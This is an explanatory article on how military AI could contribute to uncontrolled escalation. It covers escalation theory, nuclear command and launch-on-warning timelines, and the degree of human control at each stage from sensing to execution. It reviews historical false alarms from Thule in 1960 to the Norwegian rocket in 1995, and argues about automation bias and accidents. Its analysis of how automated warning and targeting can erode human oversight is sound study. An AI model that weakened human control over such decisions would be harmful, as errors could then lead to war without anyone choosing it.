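# AI and uncontrolled escalation in military crises: decision time, automated response and the limits of human control

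## What is uncontrolled escalation, and where does AI enter a crisis decision?

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A state can escalate by using a new kind of weapon, striking a new kind of target, or carrying the fighting into another country. Governments and scholars have studied escalation since the 1950s, mainly because nuclear weapons meant that a limited clash could end in the destruction of whole societies. Artificial intelligence (AI) became part of the subject later, as armed forces began to use software that learns from data to sort sensor readings, identify targets, propose plans and steer weapons. Critics worry that a crisis could now grow into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one, without any leader deciding that it should. Supporters hope that AI will give leaders better information and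 so help them avoid the mistakes their predecessors nearly made.

Analysts classify escalation by intent. Deliberate escalation is intended, as when Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, hoping to strangle the British war economy. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. When United Nations forces pushed into North Korea in late 1950, American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China might intervene. Chinese leaders found the advance intolerable and sent in their army, and the fighting continued for two more years. Accidental escalation results from something nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following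 night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

A false alarm, meaning a warning of an attack that is not taking place, does not fit neatly into this scheme. A president who orders a launch because of a false warning intends to launch, but would not have done so knowing the facts. Uncontrolled escalation includes misread acts, accidents, and orders based on errors.

Threats can deter an enemy from escalating on purpose, but not from escalating without realizing it. An enemy in the second position needs to know which acts would frighten the other side, and governments are reluctant to explain this because it means admitting where they are weak.

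The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2024) pointed out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This offers some reassurance, but it concerns how wars start, and in both Korea and London a war already under way grew larger. The record also comes from a period when people carried out nearly every step between radar detection and firing.

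### Kahn, Schelling and Jervis

Herman Kahn, an American strategist, pictured escalation as a ladder. His book *On Escalation* (1965) set out 44 rungs, more than half of which involved some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder is useful because it draws attention to thresholds, the points at which the combatants recognise that something has changed. But the two sides may not agree on where those thresholds are. In 1995 NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence site in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, and Serb leaders saw the choice as a major escalation. The ladder also implies that each step is deliberate, but states in a crisis can escalate without meaning to.

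In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Thomas Schelling (1958), an economist turned nuclear strategist, asked whether two rational players could slip into war because of what each expects the other to do. He described a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with a gun. Either might shoot only because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same. A toy calculation, much cruder than Schelling's own models, illustrates the effect. Suppose each side has a 2 per cent chance of striking first for reasons of its own, and adds half the chance that it thinks the other will strike first. If p is the total chance for each side, then p = 0.02 + 0.5p, which gives 4 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths instead of half, p rises to 20 per cent, although neither side's original motive for war has changed. The fraction grows with the advantage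 of shooting first. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely.

In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis described what happens when states, unlike Schelling's players, do not understand their predicament. A state that arms for its own protection knows that its purpose is defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. The rival can observe only the weapons, so it arms in turn. The first state takes this as proof of hostility and arms further. In this spiral, each government misreads the other, and its own actions help produce the evidence that seems to confirm the misreading.

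### Nuclear command and launch on warning

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American NC3 has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The U.S. Department of Defense requires nuclear command both to ensure authorised use under all threats and to prevent accidental or unauthorised use, a pair of duties that specialists call "always/never". The two duties are in tension because a change that makes a launch quicker and more certain may also leave less opportunity to stop a mistaken one.

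The pressure to decide quickly is strongest under launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before its warheads land. Missiles in fixed silos may not survive a first strike, so a leader who waits for the explosions may have fewer left to retaliate with. Launching before impact means deciding on sensor data alone, in the minutes while the incoming missiles are in flight. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares national practice. Russia and the United States keep forces that can launch within minutes. France does not have a launch-on-warning posture. China and India have promised not to use nuclear weapons first and typically store warheads apart from their launchers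 in peacetime, so they would need longer to launch. The Russian and US postures allow a leader to launch on warning but do not require it.

### One decision from sensor to weapon

Suppose that, some days into a crisis, an infrared satellite detects a burst of heat over an adversary's territory. Five stages lead from that signal to any response: sensing, assessment, options, authorisation and execution. Software can do part of the work at each stage, and a person can have one of three roles. A human in the loop must approve each action, a human on the loop can stop actions already under way, and a human out of the loop can neither approve nor stop them.

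Sensing turns raw signals into an object with a position and a course. Operators receive far more data than they can review, and AI can filter it. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies in September for a much broader system that would merge video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports, and display results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably two. Its alerts would include confidence scores and be usable in any of the three loop positions, including full automation.

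Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a tradeoff that every warning filter faces. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and for a given budget, stricter criteria against one error make the other more likely. Better software can reduce both errors, but someone still has to choose the balance between them.

At the assessment stage, officers judge what the object means. AI could compare its infrared signature with those of earlier launches, or check the sensors for odd readings that point to a fault. The second use matters because, as Agahi notes, technical failures caused several past nuclear false alarms. Deciding whether a detected launch is a threat also requires understanding the political and military situation. SIPRI distinguishes puzzles, such as where a ballistic missile will land, from mysteries, such as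 what an adversary intends. AI models have improved a great deal since that paper appeared, but a better model does not by itself provide the missing evidence about another leader's intentions.

Staff officers then draw up options. Software can influence this work indirectly, by organising information or predicting events, or openly, by recommending courses of action. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The obvious gain is speed. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an Arms Control Association editorial, Kimball (2026) fears that commanders under pressure will receive machine-generated options that leave out the more inventive solutions. The Bosnian episode suggests a related weakness. A program that ranked weapons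 by military effect might well have chosen the Tomahawks too, unless someone had included Serb perceptions in the ranking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the US president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. The president may take advice, but the military advisers must then transmit and implement the order. If warning systems identified an attack or an anomaly, the president would join an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other advisers. According to SIPRI, France and Russia also leave the decision to a single leader, while China may require a collective body to agree. Official pledges of human control apply most clearly at this stage, but AI could still affect the decision through the summary on the screen or the estimate of how many minutes remain.

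Execution means sending the order to the forces. In the United States, the order goes to the nuclear units as an authenticated "emergency action message" (Harvey, 2024, *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*). Software could help route and verify such a message, or guide the weapon after launch. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

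| Stage | Person in the loop | Person on the loop | Person out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Confirms each detection before others receive it | Watches detections go out and can withdraw a bad one | Has no part; detections pass from machine to machine |
| Assessment | Declares the warning real or false | Can overrule the software's classification | Has no part; the classification starts the next step |
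| Options | Approves each proposal before the commander sees it | Can strike proposals from a list already sent | Has no part; the software selects the plan |
| Authorisation | Must say yes before anything happens | Can say no before a deadline | Has no part; a rule written earlier takes effect |
| Execution | Approves each launch or attack | Can abort a weapon on its way | Cannot recall the weapon |

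A state can occupy different columns in different rows. A president may have to approve every launch while software filters and classifies detections with nobody checking. An outsider therefore learns very little from "human in the loop" without knowing which stage it refers to. Even then, the outsider doesn't know how well the person performs at that stage, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

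### How far adoption has gone

American forces have taken AI further in conventional war than in nuclear operations. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) reported in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continued, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Their main example of recent military use was intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, where the United States and Israel had gone to war on 28 February.

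Much of that work ran through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data streams and speeds up targeting. The two allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Pentagon's chief AI officer put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day, in remarks quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. In March the deputy defense secretary directed officials to make it a formal programme of record.

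Those counts of output are weak evidence of the quality of the judgements. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Press reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much the software contributed. Adoption is also more uneven than the Maven numbers suggest. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* that some early results across the services had fallen short of the hype.

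The fullest public account of AI in nuclear systems is the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of thirty specialists. American early warning already merges data from several command centres using what participants called classic AI, meaning programs that follow rules written by people. The military was probably exploring systems that learn from data, but it was unclear whether it was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Much of the American network was too old to run modern AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) is more alarmed in tone and says that integration is under way without matching safeguards. This differs less from Scharre and Depp's view than it seems to, since integration can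 be under way and still be a low priority.

The public knows much less about Russia and China. Kimball writes that both, like the United States, are racing to bring AI into nuclear command, but cites no particular system as evidence. The best-documented Russian case is Poseidon, which is a delivery vehicle and reveals nothing about how Moscow would assess a warning. Specialists at the American workshop thought that China was moving towards AI-assisted warfare under an increasingly centralised command, but conceded that they had little public information. Secrecy limits the whole field. The Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* counts at least fifteen NC3 systems worldwide and observes that most researchers study them from outside, so their claims must be modest.

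Governments face a similar problem when they assess each other. The Federation of American Scientists reports a concern that states will assume the worst, for example that a rival has connected its early-warning sensors directly to its launchers. A government that believed this would be subject to both Jervis's spiral and Schelling's fear, whether or not such a system existed.

### Nuclear risk without launch authority

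A state could keep AI out of every nuclear launch procedure and still raise the chance of nuclear war by using it elsewhere, such as to analyse intelligence. Suppose that for a week before the satellite detects its burst of heat, software has been classifying the adversary's troop movements as preparations for attack. The president who then joins the emergency conference has full authority to refuse a launch, but has spent a week learning to expect an attack. According to SIPRI, the danger of decision-support systems is that, although people remain in the process, the conditions for exercising judgement deteriorate. If the software instead correctly identified the movements as an exercise, the president would be better placed to doubt the warning.

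Conventional fighting is another route to nuclear escalation, because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. If a state used AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on such a satellite, perhaps only to gain an advantage in a conventional battle, the victim might respond as though its nuclear deterrent were under attack. That would be inadvertent escalation in the strict sense, even though no AI was connected to a nuclear weapon.

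AI may also help a state find and hit an opponent's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Mobile missile launchers survive by hiding, and software that searches imagery quickly makes hiding harder. A state that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them early, which raises both the fraction and p in the toy calculation above. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which counts against the simplest version of the fear, that any such attack would lead to nuclear use. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain survivable in the near term, even against AI-assisted attack. The smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea are more exposed, and worry about advanced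 American conventional weapons is probably one reason China is enlarging its arsenal.

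## What happened when warning systems raised false alarms?

Early-warning systems have mistaken harmless events for missile attacks since governments first built them. Most of these errors lasted a few minutes and worried no one outside a command post. Historians know five of them well enough to compare, and these five supply most of the evidence in debates about whether a human will catch a machine's mistake. Declassified memos and official inquiries cover the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 in detail. Accounts of the Soviet and Russian cases rest mostly on what participants later told journalists, so their details are less certain.

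### The moon over Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, sent a false report of a large missile attack to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado. The radar had picked up "echoes from the moon", according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an annotated collection of declassified documents published by the National Security Archive.

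A radar measures distance by timing the gap between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out many newer pulses. The equipment worked as designed, but its designers had not allowed for echoes from the moon. The computer matched them to recent pulses and therefore placed the moon a few thousand kilometres away, within missile range.

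In the usual account, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was at the United Nations in New York, which made a surprise attack on North America hard to believe. The Archive says that officers quickly realized the alarm was false, and it mentions no movement of forces.

### Test data at NORAD, 1979

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes the fixed procedure that American officers had for suspicious signals by the late 1970s. Duty officers first compared what they saw in a "missile display conference" linking four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, a backup site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. If the threat looked possible, a "threat assessment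 conference" brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president, but nobody had called one by 1980.

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed a mass attack, with 1,400 missiles on their way, according to the National Security Archive. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and Wright (2015) repeated this account in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The Archive's documents indicate instead that NORAD was testing software on its live computer system with a simulated attack, which crossed into the real warning display. Nobody established how this happened. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD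 had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, and eight minutes passed before NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown put the time at under six minutes in a report to President Carter, which is attached to White House military aide Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that within one minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing.

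Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none did. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert. Brown wanted to reassure the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event about something other officials could easily check. Bomber crews did board their planes in June 1980, and later writers may have confused the two episodes.

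Brown also assured Carter that new rules on testing had eliminated any chance of a repeat. Four months later, test data entered the live system as real data twice in two days, according to the Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980). A general was overseeing the test both times. The Air Force then built a separate test facility for $16 million.

### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, so that they could check that the line was open. In May 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

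The first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and no one acted on it. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June the SAC display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, describes what followed. In less than two minutes SAC sent its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and told them to start their engines. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After another six minutes the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed.

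Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater recorded three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real launch would produce, and the command posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's screens showed no attack throughout because their data arrived by another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

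The alarm nevertheless lasted 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater explained as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level also triggered protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack. In Washington, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off and stopped there, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser.

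Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which lead to another false attack warning. Software installed after 3 June to catch the error missed it. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines, although everyone involved now knew that the system was reporting missiles that did not exist. NORAD rejected the warning in under four minutes, according to the timeline in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes.

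### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union's Oko satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, sunlight reflected off high clouds into a satellite's sensor, and computers at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow, reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more.

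Relations between the two countries were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard, and NATO was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he judged it false. He later explained that he expected an American first strike to be massive, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had found nothing. The radars could not see over the horizon, so the lack of a detection in the first minutes was only weak evidence of a false alarm. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he became certain only after 23 minutes, when no missile had arrived.

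Petrov's story reached the public in the 1990s through General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence units. Votintsev said the army duly noted Petrov's correct actions. Petrov remembered being praised and promised a reward, then reprimanded for failing to keep his log during the alarm. He believed that an official reward would have obliged the army to punish the people responsible for the satellites. Accounts also differ on whether he immediately reported a false alarm to his superiors or waited. No Soviet forces are known to have moved.

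### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Its early flight looked to Russian radar operators like that of a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Operators followed the rocket for several minutes, until they could see that it was heading away from Russia. Some accounts add that Russian submarines went to higher readiness, while others mention only the briefcase. Of the five alarms, this is the only one in which the machine correctly detected a large rocket. The information that would have explained the launch was already in an office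 in Moscow.

### What exposed the errors

In November 1979 and June 1980, independent sensors revealed that the alarms were false. American designers had insisted on two kinds of detection, infrared satellites to detect the heat of a launch and radar to detect the missile itself, because a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

An alarm on 3 October 1979 ended in a similar way. One of three radars on the West Coast detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and reported it, with high confidence, as a missile heading for the sea off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started an emergency call to Brown and Brzezinski. Officers considered it but held off, partly because no second radar confirmed the report. The safe outcome therefore depended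 on both a second sensor and a decision not to follow the procedure strictly. In June 1980 officers did follow procedure, which is largely why an alarm that nobody believed lasted half an hour.

In 1960 and 1983, knowledge of the wider situation mattered more, because Thule had no second warning system to check against and Petrov had to judge before his radars could help. The 1995 alarm ended because the operators had time to keep watching.

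Petrov's reasoning is the most famous part of this history, and people often cite it as a reason to keep a human in the loop. It helps to test his rule, that a real attack would be huge, against the other false alarms.

| Alarm | Missiles reported | What the rule would have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | A large attack | Real |
| NORAD, November 1979 | 1,400 | Real |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 2, then hundreds, then 2,020 | False for eighteen seconds, then real |
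| Oko, 1983 | 5 | False |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | 1 | False |

Petrov's rule that a real attack would involve many missiles gives the wrong answer in at least half of these false alarms. Even where it gives the right answer, other officers might not accept it. A single rocket frightened some Russian planners in 1995 because one warhead exploding high above the country could blind its radars before the main attack. Petrov was right, and his other two reasons were good, but an officer applying the same rule in Colorado in 1979 would have needed the satellite data to recognise the false alarm.

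People caught these errors when they had something to compare the warning with, such as another sensor, a display in another room, or knowledge of where Khrushchev was. The general lesson that people catch what machines miss therefore needs some qualification. Their training could also lead them to act on a false warning. Under SAC's instructions in 1980, the duty officer had to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, and he did so twice while a nearby display showed that the sensors were detecting no attack. SAC later changed the instructions to require the officer, under most conditions, to compare the two displays first.

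This matters for the software that the Pentagon has asked companies to build, which would produce merged, scored warnings. Such software might well have rejected the false alarm of 3 June on its own, since 220 missiles had supposedly landed without an explosion. But the officers found the error by comparing raw sensor readings with NORAD's processed numbers. If a program combines the two into one confidence score, officers cannot make that comparison unless the designers keep the separate readings on the screen. The Thule and Oko systems both failed when they detected something harmless that their designers had not foreseen. A program trained on past launches may do badly for the same reason when it detects something absent from its training data.

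### How close did they come to war?

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. They found that the equipment had produced false information but that people had assessed it correctly. They considered starting aircraft engines a sensible precaution, with many steps remaining before any attack. The columnist Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses their findings to dismiss the idea of a near miss.

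Their numbers partly support them. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four alarms, or about one for every thousand of the initial conferences, went on to a threat assessment conference, and none went further.

Other officials were less calm. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Brown had found the November alarm reassuring on the whole, but in June he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He still maintained that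 there was no chance of an irreversible act based on ambiguous computer data.

Much of this disagreement is about whether "close" refers to the number of steps remaining before a launch or to how reliably those steps would prevent one in a crisis. Many steps remained in every American case, but all the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in peacetime. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false warning, or if tension with Moscow had been severe, more nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and responded in kind, an official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

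The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter after the November alarm, writing that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the reply insulting. He noted that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

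One false alarm seems to have come close to reaching the president. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

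The Archive's 2012 collection dates this call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June looks more likely, because that alarm began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington and Odom wrote that he had monitored the Pentagon's conference call on it, which he found "eerie". If June is right and Gates's second-hand story is accurate, the president's closest security adviser believed that an all-out attack was under way when the duty officers had decided that the data were nonsense. Hart and Goldwater's inquiry concentrated on the command posts, and the story suggests that it missed a weakness higher up, which is that a warning can become more convincing as it passes to people who cannot see the sensor data.

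A few days later, Odom sent Brzezinski a memo, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, that compared the American nuclear war plan with the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces that could survive an attack and let the president respond at a time of his choosing, instead of in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could offer.

The dispute over the Soviet case is about what Petrov's superiors would have done. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought the incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He believed the whole Soviet system, not only its leaders, was expecting an attack and ready to retaliate very quickly. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general who knew the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov well, feared that a confirmed warning might have persuaded the leadership to attack first.

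Russia's mission to the United Nations took the opposite view in 2006, when an association honoured Petrov in New York. It said that neither Russia nor the United States could decide to use nuclear weapons on the basis of a single source of data, and that radars and other intelligence would have had to confirm the satellite warning. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim fits what Petrov told the *Washington Post* in 1999. He said the satellite alert had gone to the General Staff automatically before he could judge it. If so, other officers had the same warning and would also have waited for the radars, which would have detected no missiles.

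Petrov was probably not the only safeguard against a cloud triggering a nuclear war, but his judgement still mattered. If he had reported the attack as real, the General Staff would have had a confirmed warning for about ten minutes before radar could verify it, while advising a leader who was ill and deeply suspicious. Nobody can say what they would have done. Documents on Soviet launch procedures and on what the General Staff saw that night might narrow the possibilities, but they are still in Russian archives.

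The 1995 alarm went higher than any of the others, reaching a president. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator, argued in 1997 that writers had exaggerated the danger and that the command system had worked. But the alarm was a mild test of that system, because it involved a single rocket heading out to sea at a time when Russia and the United States were on good terms.

### Accidents in complex systems

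The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that technologies with two properties will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The first is complex interactions, which let small faults combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators cannot understand at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows quickly and automatically from the last, with little slack for correction. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal", by which he meant that they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

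In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons and tested it against a more hopeful theory from researchers at Berkeley. They had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that organisations can run dangerous technology almost without error if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Sagan searched the American record for evidence of each theory. He found many more dangerous incidents than the official histories recorded, and that backups sometimes caused them.

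The NORAD alarms fit his argument closely, because the people who set them off were almost always trying to make the system more reliable. The false missile reports of 3 June came in a message used to check that the lines were working. The November simulation came from a software test, and the two intrusions of March 1980 also came from tests. The alarm of 6 June came from an attempt to find the fault behind the 3 June alarm.

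Sagan also doubted that officials learned from false alarms. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. Someone had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979 NORAD again mistook a simulated attack for a real one. Sagan thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual because this let them avoid asking whether the system itself was badly designed.

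People who trust the safeguards can also point to some evidence that NORAD learned from its false alarms. It launched fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980. After June, it installed a display of its own outgoing messages and stopped using the attack-message format to test its communication lines. By 1985, GAO found that NORAD had dealt with the causes of its earlier false reports, but that false events had not stopped. Blair likewise reported that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Perrow would expect errors to continue, as they did, while the Berkeley researchers would expect the improvement in officers' ability to stop them early. This evidence does not show how those officers would perform while expecting an attack.

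More caution about alarms also raises the risk of missing a real attack. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether duty officers busy tracing stray data would recognise an actual attack that followed. This is Schelling's tradeoff between mistaking seagulls for planes and mistaking planes for seagulls. Commanders who worry about missing a real attack will be tempted to automate their response, as Soviet designers partly did with a system called Perimeter.

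### Learning from alarms that everyone survived

A more basic flaw in the record is survivorship bias. If any of these alarms had ended in nuclear war, few historians would be left to study it. The fact that none did is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards worked well.

Suppose each of the five alarms had a 1 per cent chance of ending in war. The chance of getting through all five without war would be 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. If the risk were 20 per cent per alarm, that chance would be about 33 per cent, and at 45 per cent it would be about 5 per cent. In all three cases, survivors would see the same record of five alarms and no war.

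Surviving all five false alarms is about three times as likely if the risk per alarm was 1 per cent as if it was 20 per cent, so survival is some evidence for the lower figure. It seems too strict to dismiss this evidence, as some philosophers do, because nobody could have observed the alternative. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen has good reason to think that they meant to miss, although he could not have observed the opposite outcome. But five survivals are a small sample, and a factor of three will not settle a disagreement between people whose initial estimates are far apart.

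A false alarm could have led to war only through a whole series of failures. American alarms led to thousands of conferences at the lowest level, four at the next and none at the highest. The barriers between these levels are not fully independent, so this pattern is weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise be. A severe crisis would make the radar operator, the duty officer and the president all more willing to believe a warning, which would weaken every barrier at once. There is no count of minor Soviet alarms, so nobody can tell whether an alarm as serious as Petrov's was one in ten or one in ten thousand.

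Conventional air defence offers a partial check, because its fatal mistakes are on record. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. The Soviet Air Defence Forces, in which Petrov served, shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, less than four weeks before his false alarm. That chain of command had over two hours to identify the aircraft. The error rates can't simply carry over to nuclear weapons, because a launch needs the agreement of far more senior people than shooting down one aircraft does, but in all these cases trained officers fired on a doubtful target.

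## How does the time available affect the danger of a false alarm?

A president who received a warning of nuclear missiles would have minutes to judge it, far less time than the Soviet officers had with the Korean airliner. The shortage of time makes a false alarm more dangerous because the president may have to decide before a second kind of sensor could detect any missiles, and before the officers checking the warning have found the mistake. Simple arithmetic can describe both problems, although some of the numbers are guesses.

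### The time budget for a reported attack

A missile launched from Russia takes just under half an hour to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) divides that time into steps. An infrared satellite detects the rocket's exhaust within a minute. By the fourth minute, early-warning teams at NORAD and at Strategic Command, SAC's successor, must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. If confidence is medium or high, officers spend up to five minutes getting the president and any reachable advisers on the line. The head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to describe the threat, the possible responses and the likely casualties.

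The president can deliberate from about the tenth minute to the seventeenth. The Pentagon then takes three minutes to verify the president's identity and send the order. Missile crews check the order and unlock their missiles by minute 22, and the missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the time. The table applies Blair's steps to both cases, in minutes.

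| Step | From Russian territory | From a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time to first impact | 27 | 15 |
| Detection | −1 | −1 |
| First assessment | −3 | −3 |
| Reaching the president and advisers | −5 | −5 |
| Briefing | −1 | −1 |
| Sending and checking the order, firing the silo missiles | −10 | −10 |
| Left for the president | 7 | −5 |

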